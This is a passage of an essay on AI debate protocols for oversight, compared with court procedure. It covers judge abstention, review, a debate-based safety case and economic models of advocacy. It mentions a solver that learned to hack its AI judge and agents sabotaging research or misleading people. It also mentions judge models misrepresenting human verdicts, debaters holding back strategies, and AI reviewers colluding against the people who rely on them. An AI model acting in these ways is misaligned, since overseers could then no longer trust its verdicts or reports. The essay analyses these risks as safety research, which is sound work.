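| 95% | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.4 | Release |

With these costs, the engineer should refer anything between 40% and 90%. An unreliable reviewer would narrow that range, and if a review cost more than 0.8, referring would never be worthwhile.

In training, the protocol also has to specify how the debaters are scored when the judge abstains. If an abstention counts as a draw, a debater with a 20% chance of winning can raise its average score from 0.2 to 0.5 by making the debate impossible to follow. If it counts against the defender, who has the burden of proof, the critic has a reason to cause confusion. Basing the reward on the reviewer's verdict would remove both incentives, unless the reviewer is confused too.

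Michael and colleagues suggest that when a debate is too confusing to resolve, the judge should rule only for a side that has positively proved its case. The judge could then no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as proof of it, which gives up part of what makes debate powerful.

All of this works only if the judge's confidence is accurate. In the New York debates, people who finished with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. That accuracy meets a threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.91. Judges also stopped too soon. A quarter of the mistakes came after a single round, and in another 8% the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate, so nobody could answer the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues point out that requiring the judge to wait at least one more round could prevent both.

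Developers can use data to set how certain an AI judge must be before it gives a verdict. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, start with questions whose answers they know, and record the judge's verdict and an uncertainty score for each. For any cut-off on that score, they can count how many verdicts the judge would have given and how many would have been wrong. They then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, because the error rate in a small sample may be lower than the true one. If 5 of 100 verdicts are wrong, for example, the 95% upper bound is about 10%. They choose the most permissive cut-off that keeps this bound below the error rate they are willing to accept.

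When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again with a second uncertainty cut-off. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and marks the case for human review, although Badshah and colleagues didn't implement the review. In one test with a permitted error rate of 20%, the judge answered about 45% of trivia questions without searching.

The proof assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the practice questions. Debaters in training break this assumption because they change their arguments in response to the judge. If they find a kind of argument that makes the judge confident in a wrong answer, the judge won't abstain.

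An AI judge can be confident and wrong even without an adversary. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cheap AI judge that settles cases when it is confident and sends the rest to a stronger one. On prose with no reference answer, every language model tested as a judge was confident, though its accuracy was close to chance. A system that refers cases only when the judge's confidence is low would refer few of these cases.

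### How courts supervise their own judges

Courts have safeguards that don't depend on the judge noticing a problem. One is recusal, which requires a judge with a stake in the case or a close tie to one side to step aside. In the DeepMind experiment, the solver, the critic and the judge were all Gemini models. That is reasonable in research, but a company that sells the debaters and also trains the judge benefits from verdicts that make its product look safe. A judge from an independent developer wouldn't have this conflict of interest, though it might still make many of the same mistakes.

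Judges often have to give written reasons, which let others see whether the decision follows from the evidence. An AI judge could list the claims that decided the case and the tests it ran. Changes in its reasons over time may also be informative. When DeepMind's solver learned to hack its judge, the judge's evaluations became much shorter, which could have warned a developer who had no answer key. However, an AI judge's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

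A reviewer also needs a record of what happened. For a debate, this would include the full transcript, the evidence each side had, anything the screener removed, and the exact version of the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that the developer of an AI research assistant log and monitor its conversations with staff, partly to catch attempts to manipulate them.

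Appeals let a higher court correct the verdict. Addington lost before a jury that applied a version of the middle standard. A Texas appeals court reversed the decision because it thought the case required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court reinstated it because it thought a preponderance would have been enough. The US Supreme Court rejected both views. The courts disagreed about the standard, but they didn't hear the witnesses again, and Addington accepted the state's factual claims.

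Court appeals are well suited to correcting errors of law, but appeal judges usually defer to the trial court on the facts, which are the main concern in a debate. A second engineer who reads the same transcript may trust the name "safe_rename" for the same reason as the first. The reviewer therefore needs something the first judge lacked, such as a week to work through the program. People may also make better reviewers than weak AI models. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges more reliably, and their results made them worry about fully automated training in high-stakes settings.

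Who chooses the cases for review also matters. In court, the loser usually does. A losing debater can sometimes point to exactly what the judge missed, but if there is no penalty for appealing, a debater trained to win will appeal every time. And if the loser didn't notice the manipulation, it can't report it. Reviewing a random sample avoids both problems, but it reliably finds only common errors. Suppose a second team rechecks 50 of the engineer's 1,000 verdicts. If 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only ten are wrong, there is about a 60% chance that it includes none.

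Courts have disciplinary bodies that can reprimand or remove judges for misconduct. These bodies don't normally punish honest mistakes, because judges might then be afraid to rule against powerful people. A developer can retrain or replace an AI judge after a mistake without creating this fear, but it could also use this power to influence verdicts, by replacing strict judges until it finds a lenient one. An outside body could require the developer to explain each replacement and recheck the old judge's verdicts.

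Some of these ideas are already part of proposals for AI, while others are only inferences from the legal model:

| In court | In an AI protocol | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | A judge independent of the debaters' developer | Inference |
| Written reasons | A list of the claims and tests that decided the case | Inference |
| Record | Stored transcripts, evidence and judge versions | Buhl and colleagues propose logging; the rest is inference |
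| Appeal | Random re-judging by people with more time and better tools | Inference; Michael and colleagues propose continuing human judgments, but not this procedure |
| Discipline | Retraining or replacing a faulty judge, with outside oversight | Michael and colleagues propose the retraining; the oversight is inference |

### Correcting an AI judge with human judgments

In 2023, Michael and colleagues described how human supervision might work in a full training system. Developers would first collect hard questions with known answers. Skilled people who don't know the subject would judge debates on these questions, and would get training and regular feedback to make their confidence more accurate. The developers would use these judgments to train an AI judge, and then train debaters against it. People would keep judging new debates as the debaters improved and the topics changed, and developers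 would use the results to correct the AI judge.

Continuing to correct the judge is meant to stop debaters from exploiting a judge that no longer changes. The DeepMind team kept its judge frozen, so its results show why corrections might be needed but not whether they would work. For them to work, people would have to find each new trick and correct the judge before it had shaped much of the debaters' training.

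Finding suitable human judges could also become difficult. They mustn't already know the answer, because they have to rely on the debate, but they learn about a subject by judging debates on it. The AI judge could have a similar problem if it is about as capable as the debaters, because it might learn to answer from its own knowledge and ignore their arguments. Michael and colleagues think training it to predict human judgments instead of correct answers may help.

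If people trust any function called "safe_rename", an AI judge that learns to predict their verdicts will learn the same mistake, and further human judgments will confirm it.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their main concern is sabotage, such as the agent deliberately producing false results.

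The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, and it works for perhaps twelve hours before returning something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The developer trains the agent through prover-estimator debate, using an AI model in place of human judges, and continues training it during use.

The safety case makes four claims. It says that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving correct answers, that this will remain true in use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster:

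| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither side could do much better by playing differently | A proof that efficient players can reach it, signs that further training brings little improvement, and evidence that the debaters aren't holding back good strategies | Nobody knows how to get robust evidence that they aren't holding back |
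| At that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share *ε*′ of cases | A proof that the protocol works, and tests showing that human judges, and the model imitating them, have limited systematic errors | Good human judgments, and evidence that small errors don't change the result |
| The error rate stays below a limit *ε* while the agent is in use | Evidence that the continuing training is set up correctly and updates the agent often enough | This doesn't work where even a few errors could do great harm |
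| The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate | An expert analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, a calculation that the agent won't manage that many, and regular outside checks that the company follows the procedure | The agent may become more capable, or mislead people without saying anything false |

The second claim needs an indirect argument, because nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues imagine a complete debate that follows every argument and counterargument, with a judge assessing each line. It would be far too large to run, but they assume that it would mostly reach the truth. The developer then has to show that an ordinary debate gives nearly the same results. Even the complete debate could go wrong if the judges shared a bias, or if the prover used one word in different senses in different subclaims. Prover-estimator debate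 doesn't prevent such shifts in meaning, although cross-examination can.

The model that imitates human judges is another possible weak point, because it might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps to help the agent it is judging. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the model can deceive in this way, but they aren't sure the test would work on a sufficiently capable judge.

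For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and 1% of them are bad. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions and errors occur independently, the chance of at least that many in one session is less than one in a million. If it takes only five, the chance is about 97%. The argument depends heavily on how many bad actions sabotage takes, which experts would have to estimate before any sabotage had occurred.

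Errors may also not be independent. UK AISI's research agenda warns that a sufficiently advanced model might control which errors remain. An average error rate of 1% is compatible with 99 flawless sessions followed by one in which every action is bad. The continuing training should make this harder, but it can't correct errors the judge never notices.

The finished paper must meet a higher standard of proof. A version of the model debates it several times, and the company uses it only if it passes every time. If the results of the debates are independent, a true paper with a 95% chance of passing each of ten debates passes all ten about 60% of the time, while a false paper with a 20% chance in each passes all ten about once in ten million attempts. But a false paper that exploits a systematic error by the judge could pass every time.

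UK AISI's team has described a way to handle such errors. The protocol would be designed on the assumption that people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions, rather than that they are unbiased. If errors on that share could reverse the result, the protocol would report the result as uncertain. For the storage program, it would abstain whenever the case for release depended on a few judgments that could all be wrong. The developer would still have to know roughly how many mistakes people make.

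Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. Later experiments have tested parts of it. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, tested whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on questions with checkable answers, which they describe as a narrower prerequisite.

### Who checks the last supervisor

Jiang's question about who would be the Supreme Court of the AI world leads to a regress. A judge can be wrong or manipulated, so somebody has to check it. Whoever does so can also be wrong or manipulated and needs checking too, so the chain either never ends or ends with a supervisor whom nobody supervises.

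This shows that no chain of supervisors can provide certainty, but adding a supervisor can still reduce errors. If the engineer wrongly approves 10% of unsafe programs and a reviewer catches half of those, only 5% get through, even though nobody checks the reviewer. This assumes that the reviewer sees the right cases and can recognise the errors, and adding more levels of review doesn't guarantee either.

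One reply to the regress is that higher levels handle fewer cases, so they can give each one more time. The software company might allow the engineer an hour for each of 1,000 verdicts, a second team a day for each of 50 verdicts, and an outside expert a week for each of two. AI judges can share work in a similar way. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested a series of judges in which the weaker ones settled most comparisons between chatbot answers.

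This fails when the harmful mistakes never reach the higher levels. Random selection misses rare errors, and selection by uncertainty misses errors made with confidence. The company can send every high-stakes verdict upwards, but then the expert may have too many cases to spend a week on each. Extra time won't help with a question that even the expert can't understand.

Different bodies could also check one another, so that none needs final authority. An outside security firm could review the engineer's verdicts, an insurer could audit the security firm, and customers could compare the insurer's reports with their own experience. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, both miss only 4%, but the second adds nothing if it always misses the same errors as the first. Reviewers might miss the same errors because they use the same AI model, depend on the same client for income,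 or each assume that the other has done the work. AI reviewers might also learn to cooperate against the people relying on them.

The company can also compare verdicts with what later happens. If an approved program leaks files, the engineer was wrong, however many reviewers agreed. This evidence doesn't depend on another supervisor's opinion, so where it is available, it is probably the best answer to the regress. But somebody has to discover the leak and trace its cause, and by then the harm may be permanent. Debaters could also learn to favour problems that take years to appear.

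Outcomes are also one-sided evidence, because they can show the company that it released an unsafe program but not that it blocked a safe one. An engineer who hears only about bad releases will probably become too cautious. To correct this, the company could run a sample of blocked programs with invented customer files and pay outsiders to try to break in. No such test exists for many of the questions that researchers hope to settle by debate, such as whether a long-term research plan is sound.

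## How far the comparison with courts holds

Rules of evidence, cross-examination and appeals are worth copying from adversarial trials only if those trials are good at finding the truth, and lawyers have never agreed that they are. Many courts in continental Europe use a more inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge gathers the evidence and leads the questioning.

The contrast is less sharp than these names suggest. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) think it is a mistake to attribute the difference between American and continental courts to an inquisitorial way of collecting facts. They point instead to what the parties do before the hearing, how each side obtains the other's evidence, how involved the judge is, and how courts examine witnesses. The designer of a debate can also decide each of these separately. For instance, the engineer could order their own tests of the file-storage program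 and still leave the arguing to the two debaters.

### Frankel and Langbein against partisan fact-finding

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, argued in *The Search for Truth* (1975) that American procedure ranks truth too low. An advocate's job is to win, and the truth helps only some clients, so in many trials at least one skilled professional is working to keep the court from learning what happened. Historians and doctors don't investigate this way. The judge can do little about this, because both lawyers know the case far better, and a judge who interrupts with questions may make things worse. Frankel proposed requiring lawyers to disclose relevant evidence whichever side it helps and to question witnesses so as to bring out the whole truth, which goes well beyond the duty of candour.

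John Langbein, a legal historian, described a working alternative in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). In a German civil case, the lawyers set out their claims, name witnesses and suggest further questions. But the judge decides what to investigate and in what order, questions the witnesses first, and chooses the experts. Lawyers have little contact with witnesses beforehand, so they can't rehearse the testimony. American lawyers prepare their own witnesses and hire experts who agree with them, and Langbein doubted that cross-examination could reliably correct the distortions this causes. He argued that German judges' power is kept in check because they are career professionals who must give written reasons, which a higher court can review.

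Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, give some theoretical support to Langbein's doubts. In their model, two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose, and a cross-examiner tries to persuade the court that the other side has withheld something. Without suitable safeguards, such cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse.

Langbein's remedy is hard to transfer to AI. A German judge can usually understand a contract dispute well enough to direct the inquiry, but the engineer can't do the same for a program too long to read. The engineer could appoint a third AI system as a neutral investigator, but nobody would contest its report, so the arrangement would be something like consultancy. Training the investigator would also require a way to reward neutrality that doesn't depend on the engineer finding its reports convincing.

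### Fuller's defence

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher, gave the best-known defence of partisan advocates in a 1958 report on lawyers' professional responsibility, written with John Randall. A judge who investigates alone needs a theory of the case to know what to look for. The facts soon start to resemble a familiar kind of case, and the judge then notices whatever fits and sets aside whatever doesn't, without any bad faith. Two advocates prevent this by keeping both explanations under consideration until all the evidence is in. One person also can't make the best case for each side and then judge impartially between them.

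John Thibaut and colleagues tested part of this claim in 1972. They gave some participants a reason to expect a particular verdict, then had either two opposed presenters or a single presenter set out the same evidence. The expectation had less influence when there were two opposed presenters. However, the single presenter did not represent a German judge well, because nobody in the experiment was investigating anything.

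Fuller's argument is a good reason to want a critic. An engineer who trusts the name "safe_rename" has settled on a familiar pattern too early, and a critic can reopen the question. But Fuller thought that an advocate who confuses the issue to win is failing at the job. His defence therefore assumes that advocates already observe limits on manipulation, and he didn't claim that the contest would produce those limits.

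### What the economic models assume

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when competition between people who want to win makes up for a decision maker's ignorance. Suppose the engineer has to give the program a security score from 0 to 10, and the correct score is 6. Both debaters know this and can prove it. They can leave things out but can't make false statements. If the engineer is about to settle on 8, the critic gains by proving that the score should be 6, and if the engineer is about to settle on 4, the defender gains by proving the same thing. The only score that gives neither side a reason to say more is 6, so the engineer reaches the correct score without knowing anything about security or being suspicious of anyone.

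Competition alone is enough only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Otherwise, the decision maker must also be sceptical and ask why somebody has kept quiet.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares a procedure in which two opposed parties present their cases with one in which the arbitrator investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The adversarial procedure does better because the arbitrator can learn from a party's silence.

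Suppose the program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, the defender has a 90% chance of having proof. If it is unsafe, the critic has a 50% chance. Nobody can forge proof. When neither side produces any, the program is five times as likely to be unsafe as safe, because proof is missing for 50% of unsafe programs but only 10% of safe ones. The engineer should therefore put the burden of proof on the defender and treat the program as unsafe unless the defender proves otherwise. This gives the right answer for every unsafe program and 90% of the safe ones, or 95% overall. An engineer who investigates alone, with a 70% chance of finding proof either way, has to guess the rest of the time and is right 85% of the time.

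In the 1997 version of the paper, Shin adds that improving an interested party's information brings increasing returns, whereas improving the arbitrator's doesn't. In the example, raising the defender's chance from 90% to 100% would make the engineer right every time, even if the critic's chance stayed at 50%.

In the same example, debate's advantage depends on the ban on forgery. If a defender without proof can always forge some that the engineer accepts, the engineer approves every unsafe program that the critic can't prove unsafe, and accuracy falls from 95% to 75%. Equal information also removes the advantage. If both debaters have a 70% chance of holding proof, the engineer learns nothing from their silence, and the debate is right 85% of the time, the same as the lone investigator. Giving both debaters the same material is a sensible precaution against ambush, but it seems to give up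 this benefit of having two sides.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) is about effort. Suppose the company can't see how hard anyone searches and can base pay only on its decision. There may be a reason to release the program and a reason to block it. Each search costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. If only one reason turns up, the company acts on it. If both or neither turn up, it postpones the decision.

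Suppose one investigator does both searches and earns a bonus whenever the company reaches a decision. The second search raises the chance of finding exactly one reason from 40% to only 48%, because a second success cancels the first. The bonus must be 1/0.08, or 12.5, to make that search worthwhile, and the average payment is then 6. Suppose instead that the company hires two advocates and pays each one only when its own side wins. Searching then raises an advocate's chance of winning from 0 to 24%, so a bonus of about 4.2 is enough. The average payments total 2, which just covers the cost of the searches. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans remain cheaper than impartial agents when payment can also depend on the information they provide.

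Each of the three models explains why opposed advocates can be useful, and each depends on something that manipulation can take away:

| Model | What it assumes | How manipulation breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | Both sides know the truth and can prove it | An invented audit is false, and an obfuscated argument has a flaw that the opponent can't prove |
| Shin | Parties can withhold evidence but not forge it | A forgery replaces an informative silence |
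| Dewatripont and Tirole | Advocates win by finding real evidence | Inventing or exaggerating a flaw may be cheaper than searching for one |

Vaccari (2023) makes the same point about the first of them. A decision maker can rely on well-informed opponents when misreporting is too difficult or risky to be worthwhile, but in many situations people can misreport without much difficulty or risk. Checks on quotations and penalties for refuted claims can make misreporting harder or riskier. Without measures like these, a developer can't learn much about trained debaters from these results.

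*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when honest disclosure is expensive, a decision maker may, under some conditions, do worse with an extra informant. Each party reveals less because it expects the other to reveal something. A tight word limit might have this effect in a debate, since a debater who proves one fact has fewer words left for another. When concealing or falsifying information costs money instead, an extra informant encourages the others to reveal more.

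### Equal resources and one experiment

Selective evidence does less harm when both sides are equally selective. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) model an adversarial court as relying on the difference between the two parties' most favourable evidence and an inquisitorial court as averaging a neutral sample, and find that neither is always better.

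Suppose security test scores follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of one point. Each debater reports only the score that best supports its side, and the engineer takes the midpoint. The exaggerations cancel on average if each debater ran ten tests, but if the defender ran a hundred and the critic ten, the midpoint will average about half a point too favourable to the program.

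In court, the number of tests depends on who can pay for them. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial trials deliver a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that inquisitorial trials may be preferable because the state controls the spending on investigation. An AI protocol has an advantage over a court because a developer can give both debaters the same amount of computing power.

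Few experiments have compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022), who studied deterrence and settlement, knew of only four earlier laboratory comparisons, all concerned with finding facts and reaching accurate decisions. The most relevant is *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), by Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues. Participants played the parties and the decision maker in a dispute in which one party knew a damaging fact, and the researchers looked at whether the fact came out.

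Inquisitorial questioning uncovered the hidden fact more often when only the party with a reason to hide it knew about it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some hint of it. This fits the case of Samuel Bronston, whose questioner didn't know about the account in Geneva. The result also suggests that a critic who has read the whole program will be much more useful than one who has to guess what the defender's private log contains. However, the experiment can't show how much manipulation would result from training, because its participants hadn't practised against the same decision maker thousands of times.

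### What changes when the advocates are trained models

A lawyer who misleads a judge will probably appear before that judge again, and could lose their licence. An AI debater in training has no career to protect and responds only to its rewards, so a rule that nobody enforces may have little lasting effect.

But training can also address conduct that no court would have time to examine. A developer can penalise one misleading sentence out of thousands, or run the same dispute a thousand times to measure how often a debater breaks a rule. As the deterrence calculation showed, the penalties still depend on detecting the violations.

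Opposing lawyers have different clients, educations and experience, whereas opposing AI debaters may be copies of one model. If neither copy knows that a function in a piece of code is unsafe, the engineer judging the debate may mistake their silence for agreement between independent experts. The usual argument for using copies is that they are evenly matched, which helps against selective evidence but not against a shared blind spot. A developer could add a critic from another company, though this would make the debate less even.

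Courts also protect rights, sometimes in ways that make the truth harder to find. A defendant can refuse to testify, and a client's conversations with a lawyer stay private even when they would settle the case. A protocol can drop these protections for debaters but should keep them for everyone else. If the critic wants to cite the clinic patient's psychiatric notes, the patient has an interest in keeping them private regardless of which debater is right.

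People also care about how a court reaches its decision. Crombag (2003) reports in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* that participants in experiments invariably preferred adversarial procedures when they had a choice, whatever system they were used to at home. This preference is a reason for a court to let both sides speak even if doing so doesn't improve the verdict. It matters much less in a debate between AI systems, although customers might reasonably trust a release decision more if somebody had argued against it.

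Finally, court rules developed slowly around what people can remember, follow and resist. An AI judge can reread a transcript in seconds and shares only some human weaknesses, so a developer can't know in advance which rules will suit it. The best response, as with evidence rules, is for developers to test them on questions with known answers. They would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the judge.

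### The general case for borrowing from law

A growing group of researchers wants to use law much more widely in AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do it. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law, have them use lawyers' methods for interpreting unclear instructions, or copy legal structures that deal with problems of trust. Rules for debate belong to the third. The paper's own examples include shareholders' information rights and agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf and sometimes requires them to ask for clarification.

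Proponents of using law to guide AI systems argue partly from legitimacy, since the public in a democracy has some say in the law and very little in a company's policy for its model. They also argue that centuries of real disputes have made legal rules more detailed than most instructions for AI systems, and that the duty to give reasons helps outsiders supervise experts. They see law as a minimum standard of behaviour, to be combined with other methods.

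Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, compares law to a coach rather than, as is usual, to an umpire who calls fouls. In one example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of a famous motor race, when the top-rated room costs $1,000. Agency law puts the user's interests first, so the assistant shouldn't choose a worse room because its developer earns a commission. Contract law offers ways to work out what the user meant, and criminal law rules out blackmailing the hotelier for a discount. Boeglin argues that statutes and court decisions already contain such solutions in a form that AI systems can learn from.

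These arguments are more persuasive for an assistant dealing with people than for a debater in front of a judge. If a legislature has banned blackmail, its authority is a good reason for the assistant to obey, but no comparable authority backs a rule about when a critic may raise a new objection. Such a rule is worth having if it leads to better verdicts, and copying it from a respected court is no evidence that it will. Kolt and colleagues also accept that concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems, and Boeglin lists law's focus on humans among the likely objections. Perjury is a clear example because it depends on what a witness believes.

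### Simulated courts

In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated criminal trials in five stages, with language models playing the judge, prosecutor, defence attorney, defendant and stenographer. They compared the resulting sentences with the real ones in 200 cases. The sentences were closer to the real ones when the system ran the trial than when it skipped it. With the trial, the system matched the real court on whether to grant probation in 73% of cases, up from 50.5%, and its average error on the length of prison terms fell from 41% to 35%.

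Three legal experts also compared 20 simulated trials with transcripts of the real ones, without knowing which was which. They preferred the simulated prosecutor and defence attorney overall in every case, and the simulated judge in 95%. The simulations did least well on following the rules. The experts preferred the simulated prosecutor's questioning for its lawfulness in only 40% of cases, with most of the rest tied, and the simulated judge's control of cross-examination in 55%. In one trial, the simulated prosecutor asked leading questions where the human prosecutor had asked the defendant whether his statements were true. The models seem better at arguing than at following or enforcing procedure, which is a concern if courtroom roles are meant to restrain them.

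Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, came closer to testing manipulation. They simulated Chinese civil trials and had a language model score each judgment by its similarity to the real one. Over 100 cases, holding a trial raised the average score with all three judge models, by between 0.08 and 0.35 points. They then changed one condition at a time in 30 cases:

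| Change to the simulated trial | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.47 |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 |
| Different order of evidence | 5.09 |
| Pressure from public opinion on the judge | 5.14 |
| Judge under pressure to close cases quickly | 4.89 |

A stronger plaintiff improved the judgments and a stronger defendant made them worse. The researchers suggest that a plaintiff who states claims clearly gives the judge a better structure. But if the real plaintiffs mostly won, a more persuasive plaintiff would move the judge towards the real outcome whether or not its arguments were good. The scores can't separate the two explanations because they measure similarity to a past judgment and don't show which way the verdict moved. With 30 cases and no error margins, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

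*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a third experiment, which had no opposing sides. Several copies of a model discussed whether a Japanese statute supported a given conclusion, an arrangement closer to jury deliberation than to a trial. Discussion until the copies agreed raised accuracy from 81% to 88% for one mid-sized model but lowered it from 72% to 65% for the weakest model. Longer discussions also tended to reduce accuracy as the copies confirmed each other's mistakes.

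None of the three experiments trained an advocate to win and then checked whether the judge had become easier to mislead, so they don't test resistance to manipulation. AgentCourt, an earlier simulation, did let its lawyers improve over repeated cases. A similar set-up could test this if the cases had known answers and the researchers ran it with and without a particular courtroom rule.
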